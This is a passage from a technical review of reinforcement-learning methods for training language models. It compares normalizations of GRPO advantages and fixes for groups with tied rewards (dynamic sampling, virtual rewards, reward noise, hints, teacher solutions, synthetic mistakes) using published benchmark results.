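The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the cluster's past rewards give a precise estimate of its mean, and smaller when those rewards are few or widely spread.

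Suppose a cluster has a past mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.21, and $w$ is 0.8. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong, each gets an advantage of −0.59. If all eight are correct, each gets 1.37. These groups now affect the model, but the update still doesn't distinguish between answers within a group. If one of the eight wrong answers gets a bonus of 0.01, its advantage rises by only 0.024, so BV-Blend also keeps the differences in advantage between nearly tied answers small as long as the cluster's past rewards vary.

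Prompts on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty, so an easy problem in a hard cluster will keep producing large positive advantages after the model has mastered it. The running mean of past rewards may also be unstable, because the reported update rate of 0.9 gives the latest batch 90% of the weight.

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged six mathematics scores.

| Method | Average score |
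|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 |
| Past and current statistics weighted equally | 43.7 |
| Weight based only on the amount of past data | 49.7 |
| Weight based only on the spread of past rewards | 49.1 |
| Full BV-Blend | 51.7 |

The equal-weighting result shows that past rewards can hurt if the trainer uses them indiscriminately. The full method's gain of 6.2 points is large, but it does not show that the new divisor is better, because BV-Blend also changes the baseline and gives silent groups an update. A run with the blended divisor and the ordinary group mean would separate the divisor's effect from the other two.

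### The case for dividing

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives more weight to hard prompts, as the arcsine objective implies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that omitting this division may harm training when it is important to learn from problems that only one sampled answer solves.

Bay and Yearick simulated both updates on 6,000 prompts, using groups of eight and 150 training steps. The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

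Much of this gap may be a difference in training speed. In groups of eight, dividing makes the expected update 2.1 times as large at a solve rate of 50% and 2.8 times as large at 5%. Bay and Yearick do not mention tuning the learning rate separately for each version. Multiplying the undivided version's learning rate by 2.1 would make the two updates equal at 50% and leave the divided one 33% larger at 5%. Adam would remove much of the overall difference in scale automatically.

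The simulation also gives each prompt its own parameter, so progress on one prompt does not affect another. In a language model, prompts share parameters, and extra weight on hard prompts reduces the influence of the others. The simulation cannot show whether that is worthwhile, whether the model is learning sound methods or being rewarded for lucky guesses, or whether its gains carry over to new problems.

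Another argument, which Bay and Yearick cite from related work, is that the divisor acts as an adaptive step size. Adam enlarges the updates of parameters with small gradients, and dividing by $\sigma$ similarly enlarges the updates from prompts with solve rates near 0% or 100%, where the gradient of the solve rate tends to be small. The comparison works best for right-or-wrong rewards, because $\sigma$ then depends only on the share of correct answers. With graded rewards, a small $\sigma$ may mean that the answers are about equally good, which is no reason to take a larger step. Adam also averages over many updates, whereas $\sigma$ comes from a single group.

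MaxRL takes the emphasis on hard prompts further. In the limit of large groups, it maximizes the average of $\log p$, whose gradient is $\nabla p/p$. With $G$ answers per prompt, the exact weight on $\nabla p$ is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}$$

For groups of eight, MaxRL's weight is 6.0 at a solve rate of 5%, 2.0 at 50% and 1.1 at 95%. GRPO's weights at the same solve rates are 2.5, 1.9 and 2.5. MaxRL therefore favors only hard prompts, while GRPO also favors easy ones.

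In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, a small model trained on mazes did better with MaxRL using four answers per maze than with RLOO using 128. MaxRL with 16 answers beat GRPO with 128. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1 for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark.

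These results support giving hard prompts more weight, but they favor dividing by the mean rather than the standard deviation. The mean's advantage may not hold in every setting. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on problems they generate themselves, reports no large or consistent difference between the two divisors in early runs that were not a controlled comparison. The theory behind MaxRL also assumes right-or-wrong rewards, and Patel and colleagues found that MaxRL did worse than GRPO with judge scores from 1 to 10.

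### The case against dividing

Dividing by the group's spread does more harm when rewards are finely graded and noisy. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this while developing DARLING, their method for rewarding diverse answers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on open-ended prompts with a learned reward model, and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards.

| Reward and measure | With division | Without |
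|---|---|---|
| Reward model, AlpacaEval win rate | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Reward model, creative-writing win rate | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Reward model, distinct answers out of ten | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| DARLING, AlpacaEval win rate | 51.6% | 55.2% |
| DARLING, creative-writing win rate | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| DARLING, distinct answers out of ten | 3.35 | 5.49 |
| Right or wrong, average pass@1 | 23.4% | 23.5% |
| Right or wrong, average pass@128 | 53.4% | 53.4% |

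Removing the division improved every open-ended result except DARLING's creative-writing win rate, which fell by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error. Diversity increased substantially only when the reward favored it. With the reward model alone, the trained model produced 2.28 distinct answers, still far below the untrained model's 5.28.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to noise in the reward model's scores, which the division amplifies. A correct math verifier adds no such noise. But the open-ended runs also had a KL penalty, which the math runs lacked. Removing the division changes the size of the reward gradient relative to that penalty, so noise may not explain the whole contrast.

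*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes a similar test with a hybrid reward that combines rubric points, an overall judge score and programmed checks of explicit requirements. The version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation multiplies each centered reward by 6 instead, to keep the advantages at roughly their usual size. Its advantages match GRPO's when the standard deviation is 1/6, and are larger than GRPO's when it is above 1/6 and smaller when it is below.

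The two versions performed similarly at first, but the undivided one later scored higher on both the training reward and a separate instruction-following test. The fixed multiplier makes this a fairer comparison than one that lets the overall scale fall, but each version had only one diagnostic run. This result agrees with the Dark Room experiments, in which removing the division prevented collapse but could not revive an agent that had already collapsed.

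Removing the division can also stop a model from learning the correct answer format. In their tool-use experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model using GRPO with and without the division. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it, but the share of answers in the correct format was 76.3% with the division and zero without it.

The reward scales may explain this, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. When all the responses in a group tied on correctness, GRPO's division by the spread turned differences in format into full-sized advantages. Without the division, those differences had little influence. The same amplification let a useless side reward take over in the Dark Room runs, but here it may have helped the model learn formatting, which was a necessary skill.

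### Normalizers in recent training recipes

Several recipes from late 2025 and 2026 don't divide by the group's standard deviation. DARLING and the hybrid-reward recipe subtract only the mean, to avoid enlarging small differences in graded scores. *ANCORA* divides by the mean instead because that gives the weighting of the $\log p$ objective, and explicitly does not claim better performance. The open models OLMo 3 and Magistral were also trained without dividing by each group's own standard deviation.

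*Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning with tools, uses a method called RLOO++, which divides leave-one-out advantages by the batch's standard deviation and rescales them to a standard deviation of 0.3. The stated reason is stability when correct answers are rare or make up most of a group. *Reinforcement Learning* warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. This concern applies mainly to graded rewards, because with right-or-wrong rewards, a group of eight that contains both right and wrong answers cannot have a tiny standard deviation.

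### A rule by reward type

If the reward is strictly right or wrong and the verifier is reliable, dividing by the group's spread matters little, and GRPO's default is reasonable. MaxRL is worth testing when progress on hard prompts is the priority. These recommendations don't apply to tasks where many correct answers are lucky guesses, because both methods then give rare lucky guesses large advantages. Subtracting only the mean or using SignBalance reduces those advantages.

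For scores from judges, rubrics or reward models, the better default is to subtract the mean and then either apply a fixed multiplier or divide by the batch's standard deviation. A sensible starting multiplier is one divided by the typical standard deviation within a group. With a fixed multiplier, the trainer has to watch the scale of the rewards, since doubling them also doubles the reward gradient relative to any KL penalty. An exception is when small differences are reliable and important, such as passing one more test out of 100. Without division by the group's standard deviation, a group with such small differences barely changes the model, so the trainer should either rescale the reward or keep the division and set a minimum standard deviation.

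When a small side reward accompanies the main score, subtracting only the mean keeps the side reward's influence proportional to its coefficient. That influence may be too weak if the side reward represents a skill the model must learn, as the format reward did in the tool-use experiment. Raising the coefficient strengthens it without relying on ties in the main score to amplify the side reward.

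## Handling groups in which every answer scores the same

Changing the divisor doesn't help when every answer in a group scores the same. A trainer can avoid such groups, assign their answers a signal anyway, or add new information, such as a hint or a reference answer. The main drawback of avoiding them is the extra computation. Assigning a signal takes almost no computation, but the signal comes from a rule instead of a comparison between answers. New information can help the model learn something it would not have found by itself, but this usually means training on text that the model would rarely write.

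### Dynamic sampling and its cost

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong answer. As *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) describes it, the trainer generates answers to a batch of prompts, discards groups in which every answer scores the same, and draws new prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups. *Writing-Zero* (2025) calls this the key improvement in *DAPO*, but *DAPO* also changes the clipping, the averaging over tokens and the reward for overlong answers, so a score for the full method doesn't measure the effect of dynamic sampling alone.

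If every answer scores the same in a fraction $s$ of groups, the trainer has to generate an average of $1/(1-s)$ groups for each one it keeps. That is 1.8 groups when $s$ is 43%, 3.3 at 70% and 10 at 90%. Learning curves can hide this extra sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that the "steps" in reports on dynamic sampling count updates, and that there may be five times as many sampling rounds.

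He et al. compared several ways of handling groups in which every answer scores the same, running each three times on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One, plain dropping, removes these groups from the batch without replacing them. Another, their own method AVSPO, adds virtual rewards.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Answers used | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 100% | 1.0× |
| Plain dropping | 67.1% | 66.2% | 62.4% | 1.0× |
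| Dynamic sampling | 68.3% | 65.8% | 54.4% | 1.8× |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 100% | 1.0× |

The 100% for GRPO includes answers in silent groups, which have no effect on the update. Plain dropping only multiplies the average gradient by $1/(1-s)$, and Adam cancels most of a constant factor, so there is little reason to expect a gain. Plain dropping's lead of 2.1 points on MATH-500 could be chance, since scores varied by about 1.4 points between runs. Dynamic sampling scored 1.2 points higher than plain dropping on MATH-500 and 0.4 points lower on GSM8K, a small benefit for 80% more generation.

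*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found no benefit from dynamic sampling. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 70.6% on four mathematics tests when trained with dynamic sampling and 71.2% when trained with plain GRPO, and almost all of the difference came from one test, AIME.

These modest results make sense because a larger batch does much the same thing. When 43% of groups are tied, meaning every answer scores the same, a batch of 112 groups contains about 64 mixed ones. Producing it takes as many generated answers as using dynamic sampling to fill a batch of 64 mixed groups. Unlike a larger batch, dynamic sampling keeps the number of mixed groups constant from step to step. It can also save training computation, though not generation. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, checks the rewards before the trainer recomputes token probabilities, so tied groups skip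 that computation-heavy step.

*ReToolSQL* avoids repeated refills by generating 16 answers to each of 12 candidate prompts for every place in the batch. This fills the batch even when about 90% of groups have tied scores, and any place still empty contributes nothing. But it always generates 12 times as many answers as the batch holds. If only 43% of groups were tied, there would be nearly seven groups with mixed scores for each place, and the trainer would discard about six of them.

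*Reinforce-Ada* objects that dynamic sampling biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. With eight answers per group, a prompt solved 5% of the time produces a group with both right and wrong answers 34% of the time, compared with 99% for a prompt solved 50% of the time, so the easier prompt ends up in the batch about three times as often. However, plain GRPO has the same bias, because groups in which every answer scores the same contribute nothing there either.

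The share of groups discarded usually rises as the model improves, because more groups contain only correct answers. Bay and Yearick expect this share to level off below 100%, since the model still gets some prompts right only part of the time.

The filter should also use only the main score. *ReToolSQL* keeps a group if the standard deviation of its query-correctness reward is at least 0.000001. If the trainer applied that threshold to a total reward that included a brevity bonus, a group of wrong answers with different lengths would pass, and GRPO would give its answers full-sized advantages.

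### Spending more samples on hard prompts

When the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, the share of groups in which every answer scores the same falls from 66% with eight answers per group to 44% with 16 and 19% with 32. But the number of answers generated for each group with mixed scores rises from 24 to 29 and 40, so using the same large group size for every prompt is wasteful.

*Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder prompts larger budgets. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* calculates how many answers a prompt with solve rate $p$ needs, on average, before it has produced both a correct and a wrong one:

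$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The formula gives 3 answers at a solve rate of 50%, 20 at 5% and 100 at 1%. The paper presents it as the amount of sampling *DAPO* requires, but when a prompt's answers all score the same, *DAPO* replaces the prompt with a new one instead of sampling it again. The formula fits adaptive budgets better, and they need an upper limit because the number of answers grows so large at low solve rates.

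*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) samples each prompt in stages and stops once an answer is correct. Easy prompts then need fewer answers, but stopping on a success inflates the group's average reward. With two stages of four answers and a solve rate of 20%, the average would be 24%. Sampling on an easy prompt can also stop after a first stage in which every answer is correct, so the group provides no learning signal.

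*Single-stream Policy Optimization* avoids tied groups by generating only one answer per prompt. It uses a running estimate of the prompt's solve rate as the baseline, so the baseline's quality depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Choosing prompts before sampling

Sometimes the easiest fix is to change the prompt. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K. With the original instructions, the model used the required answer tags 62.6% of the time but was correct only 0.08% of the time, often because it repeated the question or wrote fragments of web code. At that rate, 99.4% of groups of eight would be all wrong, leaving only about 40 mixed groups in a run of 6,400. Adding three worked examples raised the solve rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups would be mixed. The true share is probably lower, because this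 calculation applies the average solve rate to every question.

When the prompts are sound, a trainer can try to predict which ones will produce mixed groups. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) scores prompts with a difficulty estimator that it updates during training, and generates answers only for prompts with an intermediate predicted solve rate. *LEEPS* (2026) reserves part of the batch for prompts whose usefulness is uncertain, so that its estimates do not depend only on prompts it already tends to select. *Where Groups Split* makes its predictions before the main run.

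*ThinkPrior* (2026) starts with difficulty estimates from another model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and updates them using two counts stored for each prompt. It can also be combined with dynamic sampling, in which case the selector picks four times as many prompts as the batch needs. The trainer samples from these, discards groups in which every answer scores the same, and refills the batch as usual. A wrong prediction then wastes some generation but doesn't put such a group into the update.

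*Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts that recently gave mixed groups and combines them with fresh ones. It does not store the answers, so the model always trains on its current output. This greatly reduced the number of silent groups and raised accuracy faster at first, but accuracy then plateaued and ended level with the baseline, which suggests that having fewer silent groups does not guarantee a better final model.

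Selecting prompts can narrow training more than dynamic sampling does. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, about a third of its groups of eight answers contain a success. Dynamic sampling keeps all of those groups, while a selector that skips the prompt loses them.

A trainer can also keep the prompt and change how the model samples. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) raises the sampling temperature on prompts that no longer give a signal, and reports better average and majority-vote scores in mathematics. *Save Your Saturated Data* tested a higher temperature on problems the model had solved in all eight attempts. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 29.7 for Qwen3-1.7B but fell from 38.7 to 38.1 for Qwen3-4B. The higher temperature may produce mistakes that the model would rarely make at its normal temperature,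 and learning to avoid those has little value.

### Virtual rewards

Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), the method of He and colleagues, doesn't require sampling more answers. It adds invented, or "virtual", rewards to a group whose answers all score the same, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, and computes advantages for the real answers only. A virtual reward has no text attached to it, so it has no gradient of its own.

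Suppose all eight answers are wrong and the trainer adds one virtual reward $v$. The mean is $v/9$ and the standard deviation is $v\sqrt8/9$, so each real answer gets

$$A = \frac{0 - v/9}{v\sqrt8/9} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt8} \approx -0.35$$

The value of $v$ cancels, so He et al. would have got the same result with 0.001 or 10 as with the 0.1 they used. In an all-correct group, the virtual reward is 0.5 and each real answer gets +0.35.

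AVSPO normally adds more than one virtual reward. It acts only when the share of silent groups in the batch exceeds an adaptive threshold of at least 0.1, and the number it adds is the group size $G$ times the square root of that share, rounded up. For groups of eight, this means at least three evenly spaced virtual rewards. When 40% of groups are silent, it adds six, and the advantages are ±0.73.

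Every answer in a group still gets the same advantage, so AVSPO cannot teach the model that one answer is better than another. It does raise the solve rate on average, as He and colleagues prove. Pushing down wrong answers moves probability to all other answers, including correct ones, and pushing up correct answers takes probability from wrong ones. If each real answer's advantage has size $a$, AVSPO adds

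$$a\left[(1-p)^{G-1} + p^{G-1}\right]$$

to the weight on the solve rate's gradient, $\nabla p$. At a solve rate of 5%, with $a$ = 0.73 and groups of eight, this is 0.51, which raises GRPO's weight of 2.47 by 21%.

AVSPO also makes the update noisier. At this solve rate, the answers all score the same in two-thirds of the groups. Each of these groups now contributes about half as much variance as a mixed one, if the answers' gradients vary equally widely in both. By this calculation, the random error rises by 43%, twice the percentage increase in the expected update, so each step is larger but less precise.

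AVSPO's effect on entropy depends on whether all-wrong or all-correct groups are more common. In an all-wrong group, AVSPO lowers the probability of the answers the model just gave, which are usually its most likely ones, and spreads that probability over the rest. Entropy tends to rise, but most of the probability may go to other wrong answers. In an all-correct group, AVSPO raises the probability of answers the model already favors, so entropy tends to fall. Under plain GRPO, all-correct groups have no effect, so the drift toward a single correct method slows as they become more common. Under AVSPO, these groups still update the model, so the drift does not slow in this way.

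He et al. argue that the advantages never exceed 1 and that clipping stops any one group from concentrating the model's output distribution too much. But clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, and repeated small updates in the same direction can add up. They report accuracy but not pass@k, which would help show whether the model's answers became less varied.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, AVSPO scored 3.7 to 6.1 points higher than GRPO on the six models, although five of the six scored lower on GSM8K than they had before training. On MATH-500, the gain was 5.9 to 8.6 points on four models with five runs each. A 7-billion-parameter coding model improved from 83.7% to 86.7% on MBPP.

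The researchers then varied the method on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Version | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.6% |
| AVSPO on all-correct groups only | 60.8% |
| AVSPO on all-wrong groups only | 63.2% |
| Full AVSPO, random virtual rewards | 62.1% |
| Full AVSPO, virtual rewards fixed at half the maximum | 63.5% |
| Full AVSPO, exponentially decreasing virtual rewards | 64.2% |
| Full AVSPO, evenly spaced virtual rewards | 67.2% |

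Penalizing all-wrong groups helped about twice as much as rewarding all-correct ones. The last four rows are harder to explain, because the choice of virtual rewards changes only the size of the advantage that all the answers share. With six virtual rewards, that size is 0.87 for fixed values and 0.73 for evenly spaced ones. Such a small difference seems unlikely to account for 3.7 points, so some other difference between the runs may have contributed.

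AVSPO also appears to reduce the share of tied groups by more than half, but this may be an artifact of how He and colleagues counted them. When they applied the method only to all-correct groups, the share of those groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, even though reinforcing correct answers should make them more common. The fall makes sense if they counted the groups after the virtual rewards had broken the ties, but then it doesn't measure any change in the model.

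*Save Your Saturated Data* tested a simpler version that adds $k$ rewards of zero to all-correct groups. With the paper's G − 1 convention for the standard deviation, each answer in a group of eight correct ones gets an advantage of 0.33 when one zero is added, 0.58 with three and 0.97 with eight. The training data contained only problems that the model had solved in all eight trial attempts.

With three zeros, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 30.7, compared with 28.9 for GRPO. Qwen3-4B did worse than GRPO's 38.7 with any number of zeros. It scored 36.6 with one zero and 32.4 with eight, the latter below the untrained model's 35.8. With eight zeros, its accuracy on AIME 2025 was 3.7%, compared with 27.4% for GRPO. Nearly every group in this data pushed the model toward answers it already gave, and there were few mixed groups to counteract this. Most groups in AVSPO's training data were mixed, which may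 be why rewarding all-correct groups did no visible harm there.

### Weights that vary by token

*No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2026) proposes reinforcement learning with zero-variance prompts (RL-ZVP), which also rewards all-correct groups and penalizes all-wrong ones. Unlike AVSPO, it varies each token's advantage with the model's entropy at that point. High-entropy tokens, where the model had a real choice, get a larger reward in a correct answer and a smaller penalty in a wrong one, so a failed attempt discourages exploration less.

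RL-ZVP beat GRPO by up to 8.61 points in accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and it also beat methods that discard groups in which every answer scores the same. *No Prompt Left Behind* takes this as evidence that these groups contain useful feedback. The shared score does show whether the answers were right. But entropy measures uncertainty, which can be high at a correct step and low at a wrong one.

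*Beyond Entropy* (2026) makes this objection and replaces entropy with a token-level measure of disagreement. It finds that this measure tracks correctness better. When training used only groups in which every answer scored the same, the method scored 3.2% higher than RL-ZVP on average. This test is useful because mixed groups could not contribute to the result.

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give correct answers a bonus for differing in meaning from earlier answers to the same prompt. They add it after GRPO has normalized the rewards:

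$$A_i^{\text{final}} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}} + \gamma\, n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the answer's novelty and is zero for wrong answers. The coefficient $\gamma$ does not cancel, as it would if the bonus were part of the reward. In an all-correct group, the update raises every answer that differs from earlier ones, and raises the most unusual answers most. On Qwen3-1.7B, this bonus alone added 4.0 points to GRPO's average pass@1 of 47.1% and 4.2 points to its pass@16 of 66.4%.

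### Adding noise to the rewards

Wei and colleagues' method, reward dithering (ReDit), adds a small random number to every reward before GRPO computes the advantages. In the main experiments, the noise was either uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.029. Wei and colleagues report that ReDit matched GRPO's performance with about 10% of the training steps and did 4% better with the same amount of training. The table gives final accuracy for the Gaussian version.

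| Test | Before training | GRPO | ReDit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

In a silent group, each reward is the same constant $c$ plus noise $\epsilon_i$. The constant disappears with the mean, which leaves

$$A_i = \frac{\epsilon_i - \bar\epsilon}{\sigma_\epsilon}$$

When every answer in a group scores the same, the noise ReDit adds is the only source of differences in reward. Multiplying that noise by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage by ten, so its scale cancels. The advantages have their usual overall size but are random. They average zero over repeated draws, so ReDit adds no expected push toward better answers. In a mixed group, noise of 0.029 is small compared with a reward spread of at least 0.331, so the advantages hardly change.

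When every answer in a group scores the same, the group produces no update, and ReDit substitutes a random update of ordinary size. If 43% of groups are tied in this way, the substitution leaves the expected gradient almost unchanged and raises its random error by about a third. It also removes the near-zero stretches from ReDit's gradient traces, so the smoother traces are not evidence of a better training signal.

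Wei and colleagues prove that adding noise to the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged and adds variance proportional to the noise variance. Their proofs leave out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.029, the proofs imply an added variance of 0.0008 times the average squared gradient length. In a group where every answer scores the same, the division raises that factor to about 1, roughly 1,200 times as large.

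ReDit cites a theorem that greater reward variance lowers the minimum time training needs, but a lower minimum doesn't guarantee faster training. The theorem also concerns differences between the rewards of different answers, whereas ReDit's noise would give the same answer a different reward each time.

Another possible explanation for the gains is that the noise outweighs the small reward differences in near-ties. On GSM8K, each extra character after the answer reduced the reward by 0.001, so noise of 0.029 would make the otherwise consistent push from a difference of one or two characters mostly random. This would also fit the results for Gaussian noise, where a standard deviation of 0.006 helped less than 0.029 did, even though the two settings are equivalent in exact ties.

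Random updates may also help by themselves. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which random rewards improved Qwen models, although ReDit also improved Llama and Mistral models on GSM8K. However, random rewards cut an agent's success by more than half in the Dark Room study, and JURY-RL did worse when it rewarded a random answer than when it gave the group no learning signal.

Results with other algorithms make both explanations less convincing. ReDit raised Dr. GRPO's GSM8K accuracy by 1.6 points, almost as much as it raised GRPO's. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the random advantages in groups whose answers all score the same are only about 0.03, and near-ties have little influence even without the noise. ReDit also raised DAPO's accuracy by 1.8 points. If the trainer adds noise after DAPO's filter, no groups with equal rewards remain for it to affect. If it adds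 noise before the filter, no group has equal rewards and the filter may stop discarding anything. DAPO scored 1.6 points below GRPO in these experiments, so disabling the filter could have helped.

Adding the same noise to a reward model's continuous scores had no visible effect, which is consistent with ReDit mattering only where rewards tie or nearly tie. The gains may be real, but the available evidence does not show what causes them. Adding noise only to exactly tied groups would at least separate the effect of random updates from the effect on near-ties.

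### Hints for problems the model cannot solve

A hint can turn an all-wrong group into a mixed one. *SCOPE-RL* prepares a chain of easier sub-questions for each problem before training. If fewer than half of the eight answers to the original problem are correct, the model tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. The prompt does not include the answers to the sub-questions, but the verifier has access to them.

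Half the reward comes from the sub-questions, and each counts only if all the earlier ones are also correct. The other half is for solving the main problem after getting every sub-question right. With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets the first two right and misses the third scores 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, while one that misses the first scores 0. The two attempts no longer tie, even though both fail the main problem.

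Trained with this stage alone on problems from *DAPO*, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.9% on four science and mathematics tests, compared with 55.8% when trained with GRPO. When the training problems came from Big-Math, the averages were 62.4% and 53.6%. Some of this gain comes from mixed groups, because the method also replaces those that have one, two or three correct answers. *SCOPE-RL* compares the two methods at the same number of optimizer updates, but generating a second group for every hard problem takes extra computation.

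The model writes its own answers, so the update is on-policy for the prompt with the hint. Users will ask the problem without the hint's sub-questions, so the model has to transfer what it learned to a different prompt. Some of what it learned may be how to follow a given plan instead of how to make one.

*ExTra* takes the hint from the model's own failed attempts. It selects a partial solution that the model wrote with low average entropy, adds it to the prompt and asks the model to continue. Only the new text contributes to the update. Some partial solution must have at least the average chance of success, but it is hard to find, and entropy had a correlation of only −0.23 with the chance of success among partial solutions to the same problem. Alone, this method raised pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised pass@1 by 4.9 points and pass@16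 by 6.8, perhaps because more varied attempts give it better starting points.

### Inserting a correct answer

The trainer can also add a correct answer to an all-wrong group. *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that watches a video and chooses which of two descriptions better matches a person's emotion. If all four sampled choices are wrong, the method adds the correct label with an advantage of $+u$ and gives each wrong choice $-u$. The value $u$ is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, so the correction is stronger when the model is more confident in the wrong choice.

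Adding this step to the rest of the method raised the score from 78.9% to 79.8% on natural pairs of descriptions, and from 85.6% to 88.2% on pairs with inserted errors. The task suits this step unusually well because there are only two labels, so lowering the probability of the wrong one necessarily raises that of the right one, and because the reference is short enough for the model to produce easily. By contrast, a mathematics dataset often has only the final number, and training on that alone would teach the model to skip the reasoning.

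A longer reference answer raises an off-policy problem. A policy gradient averages over answers in proportion to how often the model gives them. If a correct solution has a 1% probability, it appears in about 8% of groups of eight. Inserting it into every all-wrong group makes it appear in every group, so it has far more influence than its probability justifies. The trainer could correct for this by scaling down the solution's weight, but that would remove most of the signal the insertion was meant to provide.

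*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* reduces the mismatch by inserting a correct answer that the model gave earlier in training. The current model is usually more likely to generate this text than text from a person or another model. But the method can't help with a problem the model has never solved, and it can reinforce an old lucky guess again.

### Learning from a teacher's solutions

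Distillation trains the model to imitate a stronger teacher model's solutions. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares two versions for problems where GRPO has no signal. ReLIFT alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions to the hardest questions. RSTG distills from the teacher on groups in which every answer is wrong, and also fine-tunes on the teacher's correct solutions.

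The next table compares ReLIFT with RL-ZVP, which uses no teacher, on small Qwen3.5 models. Both use the same version of GRPO, which replays stored prompts.

| Model and tests | Before training | RL-ZVP | ReLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, text | 25.2 | 29.0 | 28.1 |
| 0.8B, images | 41.0 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
| 0.8B, video | 48.3 | 50.7 | 49.6 |
| 2B, text | 45.3 | 47.5 | 47.1 |
| 2B, images | 56.8 | 59.5 | 60.4 |
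| 2B, video | 60.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 |

ReLIFT did better on images and RL-ZVP on text and video, by about a point or less each time. Access to correct solutions gave no consistent advantage, which is surprising because a worked solution contains much more information than a token's entropy.

The off-policy problem may be part of the reason. A teacher's solution can contain many steps that the smaller model finds unlikely, and these dominate the gradient. The model also learns to continue from the teacher's correct steps, but when it answers alone it has to continue from its own steps, including mistakes. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* argues for putting the teacher's help in the prompt instead of the loss. The model then trains only on its own text, although the mismatch between prompts with and without help remains.

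### Adding mistakes to all-correct groups

When every answer in a group is correct, the model has no example of what to avoid. *Save Your Saturated Data* creates one by asking the current model to solve the problem incorrectly. The trainer puts two such answers into a group of eight, scores them 0 and uses the ordinary GRPO formula. The model can then learn from the text of the wrong solutions as well as the six correct ones, whereas a virtual reward adds no text to learn from.

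The researchers compared this method with two ways of making a wrong answer that take less compute. One changes only the final answer of a correct solution. The other keeps the beginning of the solution and has the model continue toward a chosen wrong answer. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Training on problems solved eight times out of eight | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
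| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Only the final answer changed | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Continuation toward a wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Whole wrong solution | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions | 27.5 | 35.6 |

All three kinds of wrong answer break the tie and have the same rewards, so only their text can explain the differences in results. Changing just the final answer did worse than GRPO on both models. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so it penalizes the sound reasoning before the changed answer along with the wrong number. A whole wrong solution is more likely to contain the faulty reasoning that led to its answer.

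These solutions are off-policy too, because the model wrote them when asked to make a mistake. It may never make some of these mistakes when trying to be correct. The gains were smaller on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average rose from 25.0 with GRPO to 25.6.

The method also worked when only 40% of the training problems were this easy; the average rose from 38.0 to 39.8. In a separate run, the researchers periodically checked for problems the model had newly mastered and found 443 more by step 80. They added mistakes for these as well, and accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7% over the run. That run had no matched GRPO baseline, so it shows that training can continue on mastered problems but not how much the added mistakes contributed.

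## Testing whether a fix has worked

A fix for ties often changes several things at once. Dynamic sampling puts more mixed groups into each update but also generates more answers, and BV-Blend changes both the baseline and the divisor. A fair test needs extra runs to separate these effects.

| Run to compare with the fix | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model with its best prompt | Did training help at all? |
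| GRPO with its own tuned learning rate | Does the fix beat ordinary training? |
| GRPO with as many answers, or as much time, as the fix uses | Does extra computation explain the gain? |
| The fix with its signal randomized (a placebo) | Does the content of the signal matter? |

### Equal computation, tuning and seeds

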